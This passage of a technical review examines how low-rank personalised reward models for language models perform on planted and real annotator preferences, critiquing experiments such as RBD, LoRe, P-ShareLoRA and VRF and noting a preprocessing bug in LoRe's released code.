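The impossibility theorem assumes that each choice is anonymous. If labels show that the same person made two comparisons, researchers can count how often people choose C over both A and B. In the example, this happens 33% of the time with independent rewards and 43% with correlated ones. Two labelled comparisons therefore contain the same information as a best-of-three choice of C, if the person's rewards stay the same between comparisons. If part of the reward changes at random each time, the labels reveal only the stable part.

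The personalised model in this report makes that separation explicit. The randomness in each choice is independent, and everything that links one user's choices comes from the weights $w_i$. Across the population, the covariance between the rewards of responses with features $e$ and $e'$ is

$$e^\top V\,\mathrm{Cov}(w)\,V^\top e' ,$$

so learning the basis and the users' weights also reveals the correlations. Pairwise comparisons can be enough for this, given coverage and enough comparisons per user.

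A simulation by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues illustrates the value of labels that show which user gave each response. They generated correlated preferences with equal means, then predicted a person's choice between two items from that person's ranking of four others. A probit model trained on unlabelled pairs had a median accuracy of 50%, no better than chance. Training on unlabelled triples raised it to 79%, and matrix completion, which uses labelled ratings, reached 78%. They note that matrix completion needs many observations per user.

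Labels may provide no information about how users differ if each user makes only one comparison, because no two choices can then be linked to the same user. Suppose that half the users have a weight of 1 on the only shared direction and half have a weight of −1. With one comparison per user, each option in every pair is chosen 50% of the time, as if everyone were indifferent. If each user instead judges two pairs that both differ by one unit in this direction, the user's two choices point the same way 61% of the time, compared with 50% for indifferent users. The allocation with the smallest error in Barreto and colleagues' Proposition 1, one comparison from each of 10,000 raters, may therefore be uninformative about differences between users.

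## Experiments with preferences planted by the researchers

Error bounds concern the distance between an estimate and the true reward, but a real annotator's true reward is unknown. Researchers therefore test estimators on planted preferences. They choose a reward direction for each artificial user, generate the user's choices from it, and check how much of it the estimator recovers. Because the researchers build the low-rank structure into the data, such a test can show that an estimator works when its model is true, but not that real people fit the model.

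The artificial users created by Barreto and colleagues and by Eldagla and colleagues also don't fit the theorems' assumptions. They always choose the response with the higher reward, whereas choices in the Bradley-Terry model are partly random. Without randomness, a perfect model scores 100%, so accuracies in these tests are higher than the same estimator could reach with noisy choices.

### Error and sample size

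The simulation by Lu and Negahban is the clearest check of a proved rate. The squared error for tables fell in inverse proportion to the number of comparisons, as their theorem predicts. However, every table had rank 4, so the simulation does not test how the error depends on $k$.

For text features, how the squared error depends on $k$ is an open question. When there are very many users, the bound of Zhong and colleagues grows as $k^2/n$, while the parameter count suggests $k/n$. A simulation with several values of $k$ could show which rate is typical, but the feature-based experiments in this section do not estimate how the error grows with $k$.

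The closest experiment is by Lee and colleagues, who simulated users with 20 personal characteristics and responses with 29 features, using a true parameter matrix of rank 1, 3 or 5. They measured the value gap with 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons in total, averaging over 20 runs. An unrestricted matrix has 580 free parameters, while matrices of rank 1, 3 and 5 have 48, 138 and 220. If the value gap grows with the square root of this number, as their theorem suggests, the low-rank method's gap at those ranks should be about 29%, 49% and 62% of the unrestricted method's, ignoring differences in coverage.

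The results agree in direction. The low-rank method's value gap was almost zero at rank 1, and its advantage over the two unrestricted methods shrank as the rank rose. One of the unrestricted methods also used pessimism, meaning that it chose its policy cautiously, so pessimism cannot explain the whole advantage, although it might in the simulation by Zhong and colleagues.

Lee and colleagues also varied coverage by increasing the share of comparisons that used the same two responses. Every method got worse, but the low-rank method declined the least. In another test, they planted preferences on real responses from the PersonalLLM dataset and then added irrelevant features. The unrestricted methods got worse, while the low-rank method remained stable. This fits the parameter count, since an extra feature adds one unknown per user characteristic to an unrestricted matrix but only $k$ unknowns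 to a low-rank one.

A smaller simulation in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) uses a model with five known parameters. The estimation error fell with more data (200 to 600 samples) and with more iterations of the algorithm. The model is not low-rank, but the result illustrates that stopping the algorithm early adds to the error from limited data.

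### More raters and more disagreement

Barreto and colleagues designed their experiments to illustrate their two propositions about new users. They defined 13 properties of a response that a program can compute, such as its length and its share of adverbs. Each artificial user either likes or dislikes each property, so there are 8,192 possible users. The probability $p$ of liking a property determines how often users disagree. Two random users differ on a given property 50% of the time when $p = 0.5$ and 12% when $p = 0.9375$.

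The reward model learns its own features from the raters' choices on 60,829 pairs of responses in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and never receives the 13 properties. The researchers then freeze the learned features and fit weights for 500 new users.

Proposition 2 implies that personalisation is most useful when users disagree. As $p$ moved towards 0.5, the accuracy of a pooled model fell, while the accuracy of a personalised model with at least 32 learned features barely fell. When the raters and the new users had different values of $p$, both models became less accurate, but the pooled model's accuracy fell much more.

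Accuracy for new users also rose as the number of raters increased from 20 to 100, as Proposition 1 would suggest. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Barreto and colleagues kept the number of comparisons per rater roughly constant, so the largest group supplied about five times as many comparisons as the smallest. The experiment would have to hold the total number of comparisons fixed to separate the effect of more raters from the effect of more data.

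Because of the $k/n$ term, personalisation improved accuracy only when the new user had provided enough comparisons. With 60 raters and $p = 0.7$, the pooled model predicted 62.6% of choices correctly. The personalised model with 32 features predicted 58.9% correctly after five comparisons from the new user and 70.5% after ten.

The researchers also tried fitting new weights to the pooled model's features. With ten comparisons per user, this scored 62.9%, hardly better than no personalisation. Barreto and colleagues conclude that features learned without user labels do not capture how users differ. Another possible explanation is that the pooled model has 1,024 features, and ten comparisons are far too few to fit that many weights.

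In a further test related to the value gap, two language models wrote a total of 40 responses to each prompt, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. Since the true rewards are known, the researchers could check which pick the user would prefer. The personalised model's pick won more often, and its lead grew with the number of candidates, even though the responses came from different models than those used for the training data. The test counts wins but does not measure how much reward users lost.

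Barreto and colleagues then replaced the artificial users with existing reward models, eight for UltraFeedback and ten for PersonalLLM. The rewards of these users are known but were not constructed to be low-rank. Each reward model in turn served as the new user and supplied 50 comparisons. The researchers kept only the pairs on which at least three reward models disagreed with the majority. Personalisation then matched or beat the pooled model in most cases.

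### Regret when users are diverse

Kang simulated the online setting with ten users, each with 100 prompts and 100 possible responses. Rewards depended on 25 features through ten shared directions. For every user and prompt, the best response had a reward at least 1.0 higher than the runner-up's, so the user would choose it over the runner-up at least 73% of the time.

In each round, a user compares a response from the current policy with a random one. The table gives the total regret for three values of $\beta$, which controls how strongly the policy favours responses with high estimated rewards.

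| β | Regret after 200,000 rounds | Regret after 400,000 rounds | Last round with any regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37,805 | 37,805 | 102,781 |
| 1 | 40,630 | 40,902 | 379,720 |
| 2 | 41,351 | 41,362 | 225,496 |

The levelling-off agrees with the theorem that total regret stays bounded. Regret grew by at most 0.7% in the second half of each run, whereas it would have grown by 5.7% if it were proportional to $\log T$. But slow logarithmic growth on top of large early losses would look equally flat, and there is only one run for each $\beta$.

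The theorem requires a reward gap in every model that the search may consider, but in the simulation Kang's learner searched models of rank ten without this restriction. A gap in the true rewards may therefore be enough in practice.

The reward directions of the ten users in the online runs always fit into a ten-dimensional space. The shared model therefore permits the same rewards as ten separate models, so these runs do not test sharing. Kang's offline simulations include runs with 50 and 100 users, where the low-rank structure does restrict the rewards. With 100 users, the shared model has 1,250 parameters, compared with 2,500 for separate models. Average regret fell roughly exponentially as the total number of comparisons rose to 100,000, which matches the shape predicted by the offline theorem. Kang did not compare the rate of decline with the constant in the theorem.

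All of these populations satisfy the diversity condition, so the simulations do not show what happens without it. The theorem's other assumptions already imply the condition. A more useful experiment would fix the basis after training and then add users whose tastes no training user shares.

### Sixty artificial personas

Eldagla and colleagues built the most detailed test of whether an estimator can recover individual users. They call their signed-weight estimator Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD). The construction has four steps:

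1. A language model writes pairs of responses that differ in one concept. The average difference in their features gives a direction for that concept, and the researchers use ten such directions.
2. Each of 60 personas likes a few concepts and dislikes a few others, which determines the persona's true reward direction.
3. For each of 60 prompts, the language model writes 20 responses, one for the high end and one for the low end of each concept. All personas judge the same responses.
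4. Each persona chooses the response with the higher reward. The researchers leave out pairs that are nearly tied.

Sharing responses across personas in step 3 matters because, if each persona judged responses written specially for it, a single direction that detected these responses could predict every persona's choices without any personalisation.

The result is 14,400 pairs, or 240 per persona. For 37% of the distinct pairs, at least two personas make opposite choices. The researchers hold out whole prompts for testing, so the model cannot succeed by remembering responses. On one split of the data, the accuracies were:

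| Reward direction | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base reward model | 48.0% |
| One direction fitted to everyone | 52.2% |
| Direction fitted to another persona | 57.7% |
| Direction fitted to the persona itself | 91.1% |
| True direction | 100% |

Personalisation is clearly necessary here, and the estimator achieves most of the possible gain. Of the theorems, Park and colleagues' bound on the average error in reward differences fits this result best. The theorems for individual users do not apply, because they require many more than 4,096 comparisons per user.

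The control is a weaker test of learning several directions, because a single direction accounts for nearly all the accuracy. RBD reaches 89.0% at $k = 1$, where a model with one signed direction can only separate personas who like that direction from those who dislike it. LoRe stays at chance (50.9%) at $k = 1$ because of its simplex weights. Adding directions beyond $k = 4$ brought no further gain.

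One likely reason is that the concepts overlap. Eldagla and colleagues took the ten concepts from a set of twelve, and measured the effective rank of that set as 5.2. It would be 12 if the concepts' directions were perpendicular.

### Good prediction without identification

To test identification, Eldagla and colleagues checked whether each persona's estimated direction was closer in angle to its own true direction than to any other persona's. They varied the number of personas and how much the personas' tastes differed. RBD identified only about half of the personas correctly, which is much worse than an accuracy of 91% might suggest. This was still well above chance, and across 12 paired runs RBD's rate was 15.6 percentage points higher than LoRe's.

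The model with $k = 1$ predicts 89% of choices, but at most two of the 60 personas can have a correct match. All its estimated directions lie on one line, so they point only two ways, and each has a single closest persona.

The comparisons also leave most of the feature space uncovered, because each is between two of the 20 responses to the same prompt. Across the 60 prompts, the feature differences span at most $60 \times 19 = 1{,}140$ of the 4,096 dimensions, and the choices contain no information about the rest. Accurate reward differences therefore do not imply accurate parameters in this experiment, and the bounds for the shared space depend on that implication. The results support the theorems about prediction but do not test those about subspace distance.

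### A signal planted in real embeddings

Artificial responses may be easier to learn from than real ones, so Eldagla and colleagues also planted preferences in the features of real PRISM responses. They first added a preference shared by everyone, a "fluency" direction, to every comparison. The estimated population direction had a cosine of 0.98 with it. A different learning rate raised the cosine above 0.99999, so the small error in the first estimate came from the search rather than a lack of data.

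The test of personalisation uses two groups with opposite tastes and 15 comparisons per user. The researchers pick a direction $r$, remove the existing variation along it from each feature difference, and add a signal that points along $r$ for one group and along $-r$ for the other. A strength of 1 means that the signal is as long as the median feature difference. These are the results for a random $r$:

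| Signal strength | Held-out accuracy | Alignment of learned space with $r$ | Users matched to the right group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.9% | 0.002 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 82.7% | 0.671 | 99% |
| 4 | 82.6% | 0.099 | 100% |

Directions for the concepts "confidence" and "fluency" gave nearly the same results. At strength 0.5, the users' own directions scored 88% and a single pooled direction scored 57%, so 15 comparisons per user are enough to learn this kind of difference. Matching is much easier than with the personas, because there are only two possible directions and they are opposites.

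The last row again shows that prediction and identification can differ. Increasing the signal from 0.5 to 4 left accuracy unchanged, but alignment fell from 0.67 to 0.10. When the signal is strong, prediction does not require precise alignment. Even if a learned direction has a cosine of only 0.1 with $r$, a signal of strength 4 contributes 0.4 to the reward difference, in units of the median length, while the other features would typically contribute about 0.016 along a random direction in 4,096 dimensions.

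By the same calculation, even the weaker planted signal, at 0.5, is about 32 times the typical variation along a random direction. RBD's personal weights brought no reliable gain on the unmodified PRISM data, and the injection test makes it unlikely that the estimator missed a preference as strong and simple as the planted one. The estimator could still have missed weaker preferences, or ones spread over many directions.

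## Experiments with the choices of real annotators

Experiments with real annotators mostly report held-out accuracy. A personalised model can score higher than a pooled one because it has learned how users differ, or because it has learned more accurately what they have in common. The most informative experiments separate these explanations by removing the personal part of the fitted model, or by predicting each user's choices with the reward learned for another user.

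### Five annotators of Reddit summaries

Liu and colleagues tested P-ShareLoRA on TL;DR, a dataset in which annotators choose between two summaries of a Reddit post. They took the five annotators with the most comparisons and used 5,373 comparisons from each for training and 1,238 for testing. The baselines were a single LoRA correction for everyone, a separate one for each annotator, and a version of Park and colleagues' method that gives each annotator their own copy of the last 30% of the network's layers.

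| Language model | Best earlier method | Best version of P-ShareLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 66.13% | 66.93% |
| Llama-3 8B | 73.25% | 74.65% |

On 6,190 test comparisons, these gains amount to about 50 and 87 more correct predictions. If the two methods made different predictions on a tenth of the comparisons, the standard error of each gain would be 0.4 percentage points. The gain on Llama-3 would then be too large to explain by the choice of test data, while the gain on GPT-J would be borderline. This calculation leaves out the variation between training runs. Moving from GPT-J to Llama-3 adds 7.7 points, far more than changing the method does.

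On Llama-3, P-ShareLoRA also beat both the single correction and the separate corrections for most of the annotators. This suggests that these five people differ in ways that can be learned from thousands of comparisons. However, the experiment provides little evidence about users with few comparisons. With only five users, sharing cuts the number of trained parameters by just 40% for a square parameter matrix.

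Sharing the output-side LoRA factor across annotators gave higher accuracy than sharing the input-side one, for every annotator and both language models. The two choices have the same number of parameters when the matrices are square. The theorems' guarantees for them would differ only through the singular values of the users' true residuals, which are unknown here.

### Three starts for the same model

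P-ShareLoRA performed best on GPT-J when it was initialised from a common correction trained on everybody's data for two epochs, and best on Llama-3 when that training lasted only 0.3 of an epoch. Liu and colleagues report that both initialisations beat the baselines on both models, but they do not claim this for the standard initialisation, which has no pooled training. The theorems cannot explain any of these differences because they assume that the optimiser finds the maximum of the likelihood.

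The comparison also mixes the effect of more pooled training with that of less personal training. Every run lasts three epochs, so personal training gets all three with the standard start, 2.7 after the short warm-up and one after the long one. After two pooled epochs, personal training also starts at a third of the original learning rate, which then falls linearly, so the personal phase accounts for only about a ninth of the learning rate summed over the whole run.

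The long warm-up therefore keeps each annotator's correction close to the common one, much as early stopping or a penalty would. Its success on GPT-J may mean that it led training to a better region of the search space, or that less personalisation worked better. Training every version to convergence would distinguish between these explanations.

### LoRe's published gains and a rerun

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe with much less data per person. For TL;DR, they divided 40 annotators into 20 training users and 20 new users. Each training user supplied 100 or 150 comparisons, and each new user supplied 50 for fitting their weights. For PRISM, they used 643 training users and 643 new users, with about four comparisons each. They repeated every experiment on 20 random splits.

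Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) later ran LoRe with five random seeds as a baseline for their method in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. The table gives accuracy averaged over training users and new users, with standard deviations.

| Data | Pooled, original | LoRe, original | Pooled, rerun | LoRe, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
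| TL;DR, 100 comparisons | 60.0 ± 1.3 | 65.6 ± 1.1 | 59.5 ± 0.7 | 61.3 ± 0.6 |
| TL;DR, 150 comparisons | 63.7 ± 1.2 | 66.5 ± 1.0 | 60.9 ± 0.5 | 61.7 ± 0.6 |
| PRISM | 62.5 ± 1.1 | 71.0 ± 0.8 | 60.1 ± 0.5 | 60.0 ± 0.9 |

In the rerun, LoRe's lead on TL;DR is much smaller, and its 8.5-point lead on PRISM disappears. The rerun fine-tunes a whole 0.6-billion-parameter language model, whereas the original experiments use frozen features from an 8-billion-parameter reward model. It also has more data per PRISM user, with about nine comparisons for each training user, which should have made personalisation easier.

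In both sets of TL;DR results, LoRe's lead over the pooled model shrinks by at least half when each user supplies 150 comparisons instead of 100. If the lead came from learning individual tastes, we would expect it to grow with more data per user. It more likely arises because the pooled baseline overfits when data are scarce, while LoRe's average over several reward directions is more stable.

The original PRISM result was also surprising because LoRe had so little data on each new user. With about four comparisons from each, it scored 71.0% on new users, ten points more than the pooled model. In Barreto and colleagues' test with artificial users, the personalised model was still worse than the pooled one after five comparisons, even though those users had clear and consistent tastes.

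### The formatting fault in LoRe's code

Eldagla and colleagues found a bug in LoRe's released preprocessing code. The code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a list, so the rejected responses had brackets and quotation marks around them when inserted into the reward model's input template. A model could therefore identify the rejected response by its punctuation in both the training and test data.

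LoRe's held-out accuracy was about 98% with the fault. Giving both responses the same format reduced it to about 59%, no better than the base reward model. The fault also made all columns of the basis converge on the single direction that detects the punctuation.

Eldagla and colleagues corrected a second mistake. The code had loaded a column from an internal layer instead of the base model's reward direction, which serves as the baseline and as the target of LoRe's optional penalty.

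Eldagla and colleagues report that LoRe's developers indicated, in private correspondence, that the preprocessing fault had affected the published accuracies. The size of the effect is unclear. The released code gives 98% on PRISM, but Bose and colleagues reported 71.0%, so the published experiments cannot have contained the fault in exactly this form. The fault alone also does not explain LoRe's lead over the pooled model, which should have benefited just as much because one shared direction is enough to detect the punctuation. Eldagla and colleagues did not rerun the TL;DR experiments. Lee, Kweon and colleagues did, and the smaller gains they found are the better guide for that dataset.

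### A shared gain but no personal gain

Eldagla and colleagues test the personal weights most directly. Their estimator, RBD, splits each user's weights into a population part and a personal part. Their main dataset, Community Alignment, contains the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries. They sampled 200 users from those with at least 50 usable comparisons in English, and the sampled users had a median of 225 comparisons each. They used about 60% of the data for training, and fitted RBD and the corrected LoRe with up to 20 shared directions and five random seeds.

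The base reward model correctly predicted 64.0% of held-out choices. RBD scored 3.0 ± 0.4 points higher at every rank. LoRe nearly matched the base model at rank 1 but scored 3.2 ± 0.5 points lower at ranks of five and above because it overfitted. It predicted 99.5% of its training choices but only 61% of the held-out ones, compared with 72.5% and 67% for RBD.

RBD's gain came entirely from the population part. Setting every personal term to zero changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points. Eldagla and colleagues removed the penalty on the personal terms to check whether it had suppressed them, and got the same result. They also got the same result when they looked only at users with at least 200 or 250 comparisons. On PRISM, a user's own reward direction predicted that user's choices no better than another user's direction did.

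New users did not benefit from personal weights either. The researchers fitted the model to 140 users, froze the basis and the population part, and learned personal terms for the other 60. The base model scored 63.8% on these new users.

| Comparisons from each new user | Population direction | With personal terms | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
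| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The loss is largest with the fewest comparisons, which is consistent with the $k/n$ term in the theorems. The population direction works as well for new users as for the users whose data it was trained on.

Training with personal terms may improve the population direction, but this has not been tested. Eldagla and colleagues also fitted a single direction by logistic regression. On one split of Community Alignment it scored 64.9%, while RBD's population direction scored 70.5%, although both models give everyone the same reward. RBD's penalty may be better tuned, or the personal terms may absorb individual quirks during training and keep them out of the population direction. Ruling out the second explanation would take a pooled model trained with the same penalty but without personal terms, since removing the terms after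 training does not undo their effect on the population direction.

### How the learned direction relates to the base reward

RBD's population direction is almost perpendicular to the base model's reward direction. The cosine between them is 0.012 on PRISM and 0.055 on Community Alignment, while two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value. But the responses' scores along the two directions have a correlation of 0.63 on PRISM and 0.75 on Community Alignment.

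Both can be true because the features vary much more in some directions than in others. A small component along a highly variable direction can dominate the scores while barely affecting the angle. Eldagla and colleagues tested this by removing the component along the base direction from the population direction:

| Direction | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Base reward model | 59.0% | 63.6% |
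| Population direction | 63.3% | 70.5% |
| Population direction without the base component | 62.9% | 66.3% |

They say that removing the component does not change accuracy, and conclude that the gain does not come from the base direction. Accuracy barely changes on PRISM, but on Community Alignment it falls by 4.2 points, more than half of the population direction's lead over the base model.

The angle is also misleading when comparing two fits. When the researchers split 941 users into halves and fitted each separately, the population directions had a cosine of only 0.37. But the scores had a correlation of 0.92, and each direction predicted the other half's choices almost equally well. The theorems about subspace distance therefore concern a quantity that real data may determine poorly even when predictions are stable.

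The population direction does not transfer well between datasets. The one learned on PRISM scored 59.8% on Community Alignment, which is worse than the base model. Some of what RBD learns is therefore specific to the people, prompts or responses in each dataset.

None of these experiments uses a base reward model as a fixed reference $\theta_0$, as the theorems do. Eldagla and colleagues also switched off LoRe's optional pull towards the base direction, and describe this as the most favourable setting for LoRe. This is surprising, because LoRe scored below the base model at most ranks, and a strong enough pull would make every column parallel to the base direction and so recover the base model's accuracy. A direct test of the reference would fit the same low-rank model twice, once with $\theta_0 = 0$ and once with $\theta_0$ set to the base reward.

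### Starting values and unfinished training

While tuning RBD, Eldagla and colleagues found that the random starting values alone changed validation accuracy by about 3 points in either direction, but the penalty strength changed it by only about 0.1 points. Comparing penalties from different starting values would therefore have selected the luckiest ones, so they used the same starting values for every configuration. The effect of the starting values is as large as RBD's gain over the base model and larger than P-ShareLoRA's gains on TL;DR.

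Longer training removes much of the effect of the starting point. In a separate check with 941 users, population directions from ten random starting points had an average cosine of 0.82 after 1,500 iterations and 0.9999 after 10,000. Test accuracy rose only from 68.0% to 68.1%. This convergence is plausible because the personal terms were negligible, and without them RBD is a penalised logistic regression for one direction, a convex problem with a single solution. The starting point may still matter when personal differences are large.

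The spectral start of Shenfeld and colleagues needs several people to judge the same pair, so it fails on the original PRISM data. In that data, each column of the choice table has at most one non-zero entry, so the rows for different users are perpendicular. The strongest patterns in such a table correspond to the individual users with the most non-zero entries and contain no information about shared tastes. This may be one reason Lee, Kweon and colleagues found the method unstable on PRISM and left it out of some comparisons.

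### Higher accuracy from modelling uncertainty

Lee, Kweon and colleagues propose variational reward factorisation (VRF), which represents each user's tastes as a probability distribution rather than a single set of weights. A neural network computes the distribution from the user's comparisons and narrows it as the user makes more comparisons. The user's weights depend on how close this distribution is to each of $k$ learned reference distributions. The training loss makes predictions less confident when the shared reward functions disagree about a pair.

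VRF's accuracy on PRISM was 61.8 ± 0.3%, compared with 60.1 ± 0.5% for the pooled model. On TL;DR with 150 comparisons per training user, VRF reached 62.9 ± 1.1% and the pooled model 60.9 ± 0.5%. These gains are more convincing than LoRe's, but they may not come from personalisation. With the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, VRF still had personal weights, but its accuracy on PRISM dropped to 58.2%, below that of the pooled model.

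The pooled baseline was also badly overconfident. Its average negative log-likelihood on PRISM was 0.686, hardly better than the 0.693 from assigning every choice a probability of 50%. VRF's was 0.635. Some of VRF's gain may therefore come from a loss that prevents overconfidence, and that loss could help a pooled model too.

VRF's lead over its closest competitor, PAL, was largest when a new user had made only one comparison. One choice gives little information about a person, so the lead probably comes from a better default reward. Lee, Kweon and colleagues did not try replacing each user's weights with the population average, the change that eliminated the apparent benefit of personalisation in RBD.

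Larger language models helped only slightly. Increasing the size from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raised VRF's accuracy on PRISM from 60.9% to 61.6%, with a less resource-intensive form of fine-tuning than in the main experiment. Training took 5.5 times as long.

### A trial with 28 volunteers

Researchers need new comparisons to find out whether people prefer the responses that a personalised system writes for them. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore recruited 28 volunteers to test PReF, whose shared reward functions they had learned from artificial users with preferences about attributes such as length. Each volunteer made 15 comparisons, from which the system estimated their weights on these functions. The volunteer then made 15 more, each between a default response from GPT-4o and a version adapted to their estimated tastes.

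The volunteers chose the adapted version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%. If all 420 test choices were independent, the interval would be less than half as wide. The reported width would make sense if some volunteers benefited much more than others.

This is the only experiment here in which real people judged the output of a personalised system, so it comes closest to measuring the value gap. But it lacks a control for improvements that everyone would like. The adapted responses may have won because most volunteers preferred, say, shorter text. Giving each volunteer some responses adapted to another volunteer's weights would show how much of the 67% depends on personal differences.

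Shenfeld and colleagues report much stronger results on PRISM, with adapted responses winning about 80% of comparisons after ten choices from a new user. However, language models playing the participants both made the choices and judged the responses. A simulated participant follows a written profile and may be more consistent than a person.

### Too little data

Personalisation brought no gain on Community Alignment or PRISM, but this does not show that people have the same tastes. Eldagla and colleagues limit their conclusion to what RBD can recover from the available data, with one base reward model and two datasets. The planted-preference tests make strong, simple differences between people unlikely, but weaker or more complex ones remain possible.

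A rough calculation shows how large a difference RBD could have missed. Suppose that the shared part of the reward difference between two responses is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Knowing it exactly would then predict about 67% of choices, which matches RBD's accuracy. Now add a personal part with standard deviation $\tau$, which lies in eight known directions. Estimating the eight weights from $n$ comparisons produces a mean squared error of about $4k/n = 32/n$, so the best estimate recovers a fraction

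$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+32/n}$$

of the personal variance. The table converts this into accuracy gained over the shared reward, in percentage points. RBD had about 135 training comparisons from a typical Community Alignment user, and the planted test on PRISM used 15.

| Size of personal differences, τ | Weights known exactly | 15 comparisons | 135 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | less than 0.1 | 0.2 |
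| 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 1.0 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 6.0 |

If personal differences were half as large as the shared part, RBD should have gained about a point on Community Alignment, which would have been detectable. If they were only 0.3 times as large, the gain would have been too small to distinguish from noise. On PRISM, even differences half as large as the shared part would have been undetectable.

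Accuracy is also an insensitive measure. If weights differ by 0.3, even knowing them perfectly would raise accuracy by less than a percentage point, because differences of that size rarely change which response has the higher reward. They could matter more in policy training, which can search among many responses for those a particular user likes.

The check on users with at least 250 comparisons adds little, because these users have only about 150 training comparisons or slightly more. Having that many reduces the typical error in the personal part only from 0.49 to 0.46. A stronger test would apply RBD to the TL;DR annotators, who have thousands of comparisons each.

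### Weak diversity

A second possibility is that the people in these datasets mostly want the same things. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) offers some support for this. It found that reward models with no information about the user still scored above chance on a test designed for personalisation, and attributes this to a partial overlap involving users' personal preferences. A pooled reward can therefore do fairly well even when users differ.

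The selection of users may also have reduced diversity. Community Alignment covers five countries, but Eldagla and colleagues kept only English comparisons, which may have removed much of the cultural variation. TL;DR annotators all perform the same narrow task, and differences in how they apply the instructions may look like differences in taste.

Annotators may disagree because they have different stable tastes or because they judge inconsistently, and only stable tastes can be learned. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found only moderate agreement among trained annotators who rated personalised responses, and reward models reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with the human ratings. The annotators' disagreement alone does not establish that their tastes differ. Asking the same people to judge some pairs twice would separate the two causes.

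### The wrong model

Finally, personal tastes may exist but not fit the model. RBD and LoRe use frozen features from a reward model trained on pooled preferences, and such training does little to preserve information about the qualities on which people disagree. In Barreto and colleagues' planted test, learning new weights on pooled features hardly helped, although this may also be because each user had only ten comparisons. P-ShareLoRA changes the network's internal layers, which may partly explain its gains on TL;DR, but it also had far more data per person.

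The models also assume that a user's weights are the same for every prompt. Someone may want brief answers to factual questions and long answers to personal ones. If the features do not distinguish these cases, the two preferences partly cancel in the fitted weights, and neither more comparisons nor a higher rank will recover them.

The three explanations imply different results as data grow. If the problem is too little data, the gain from personalisation should rise with the number of comparisons per user. If annotators differ little, the gain should stay small even for a flexible model with thousands of comparisons. If the low-rank model is wrong, a flexible separate model for each user should eventually outperform it. Liu and colleagues compared separate and shared corrections only at 5,373 comparisons per annotator, where shared corrections still did better for most annotators. Repeating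 the comparison at several sample sizes, with a pooled model tuned equally well, would show which explanation fits.
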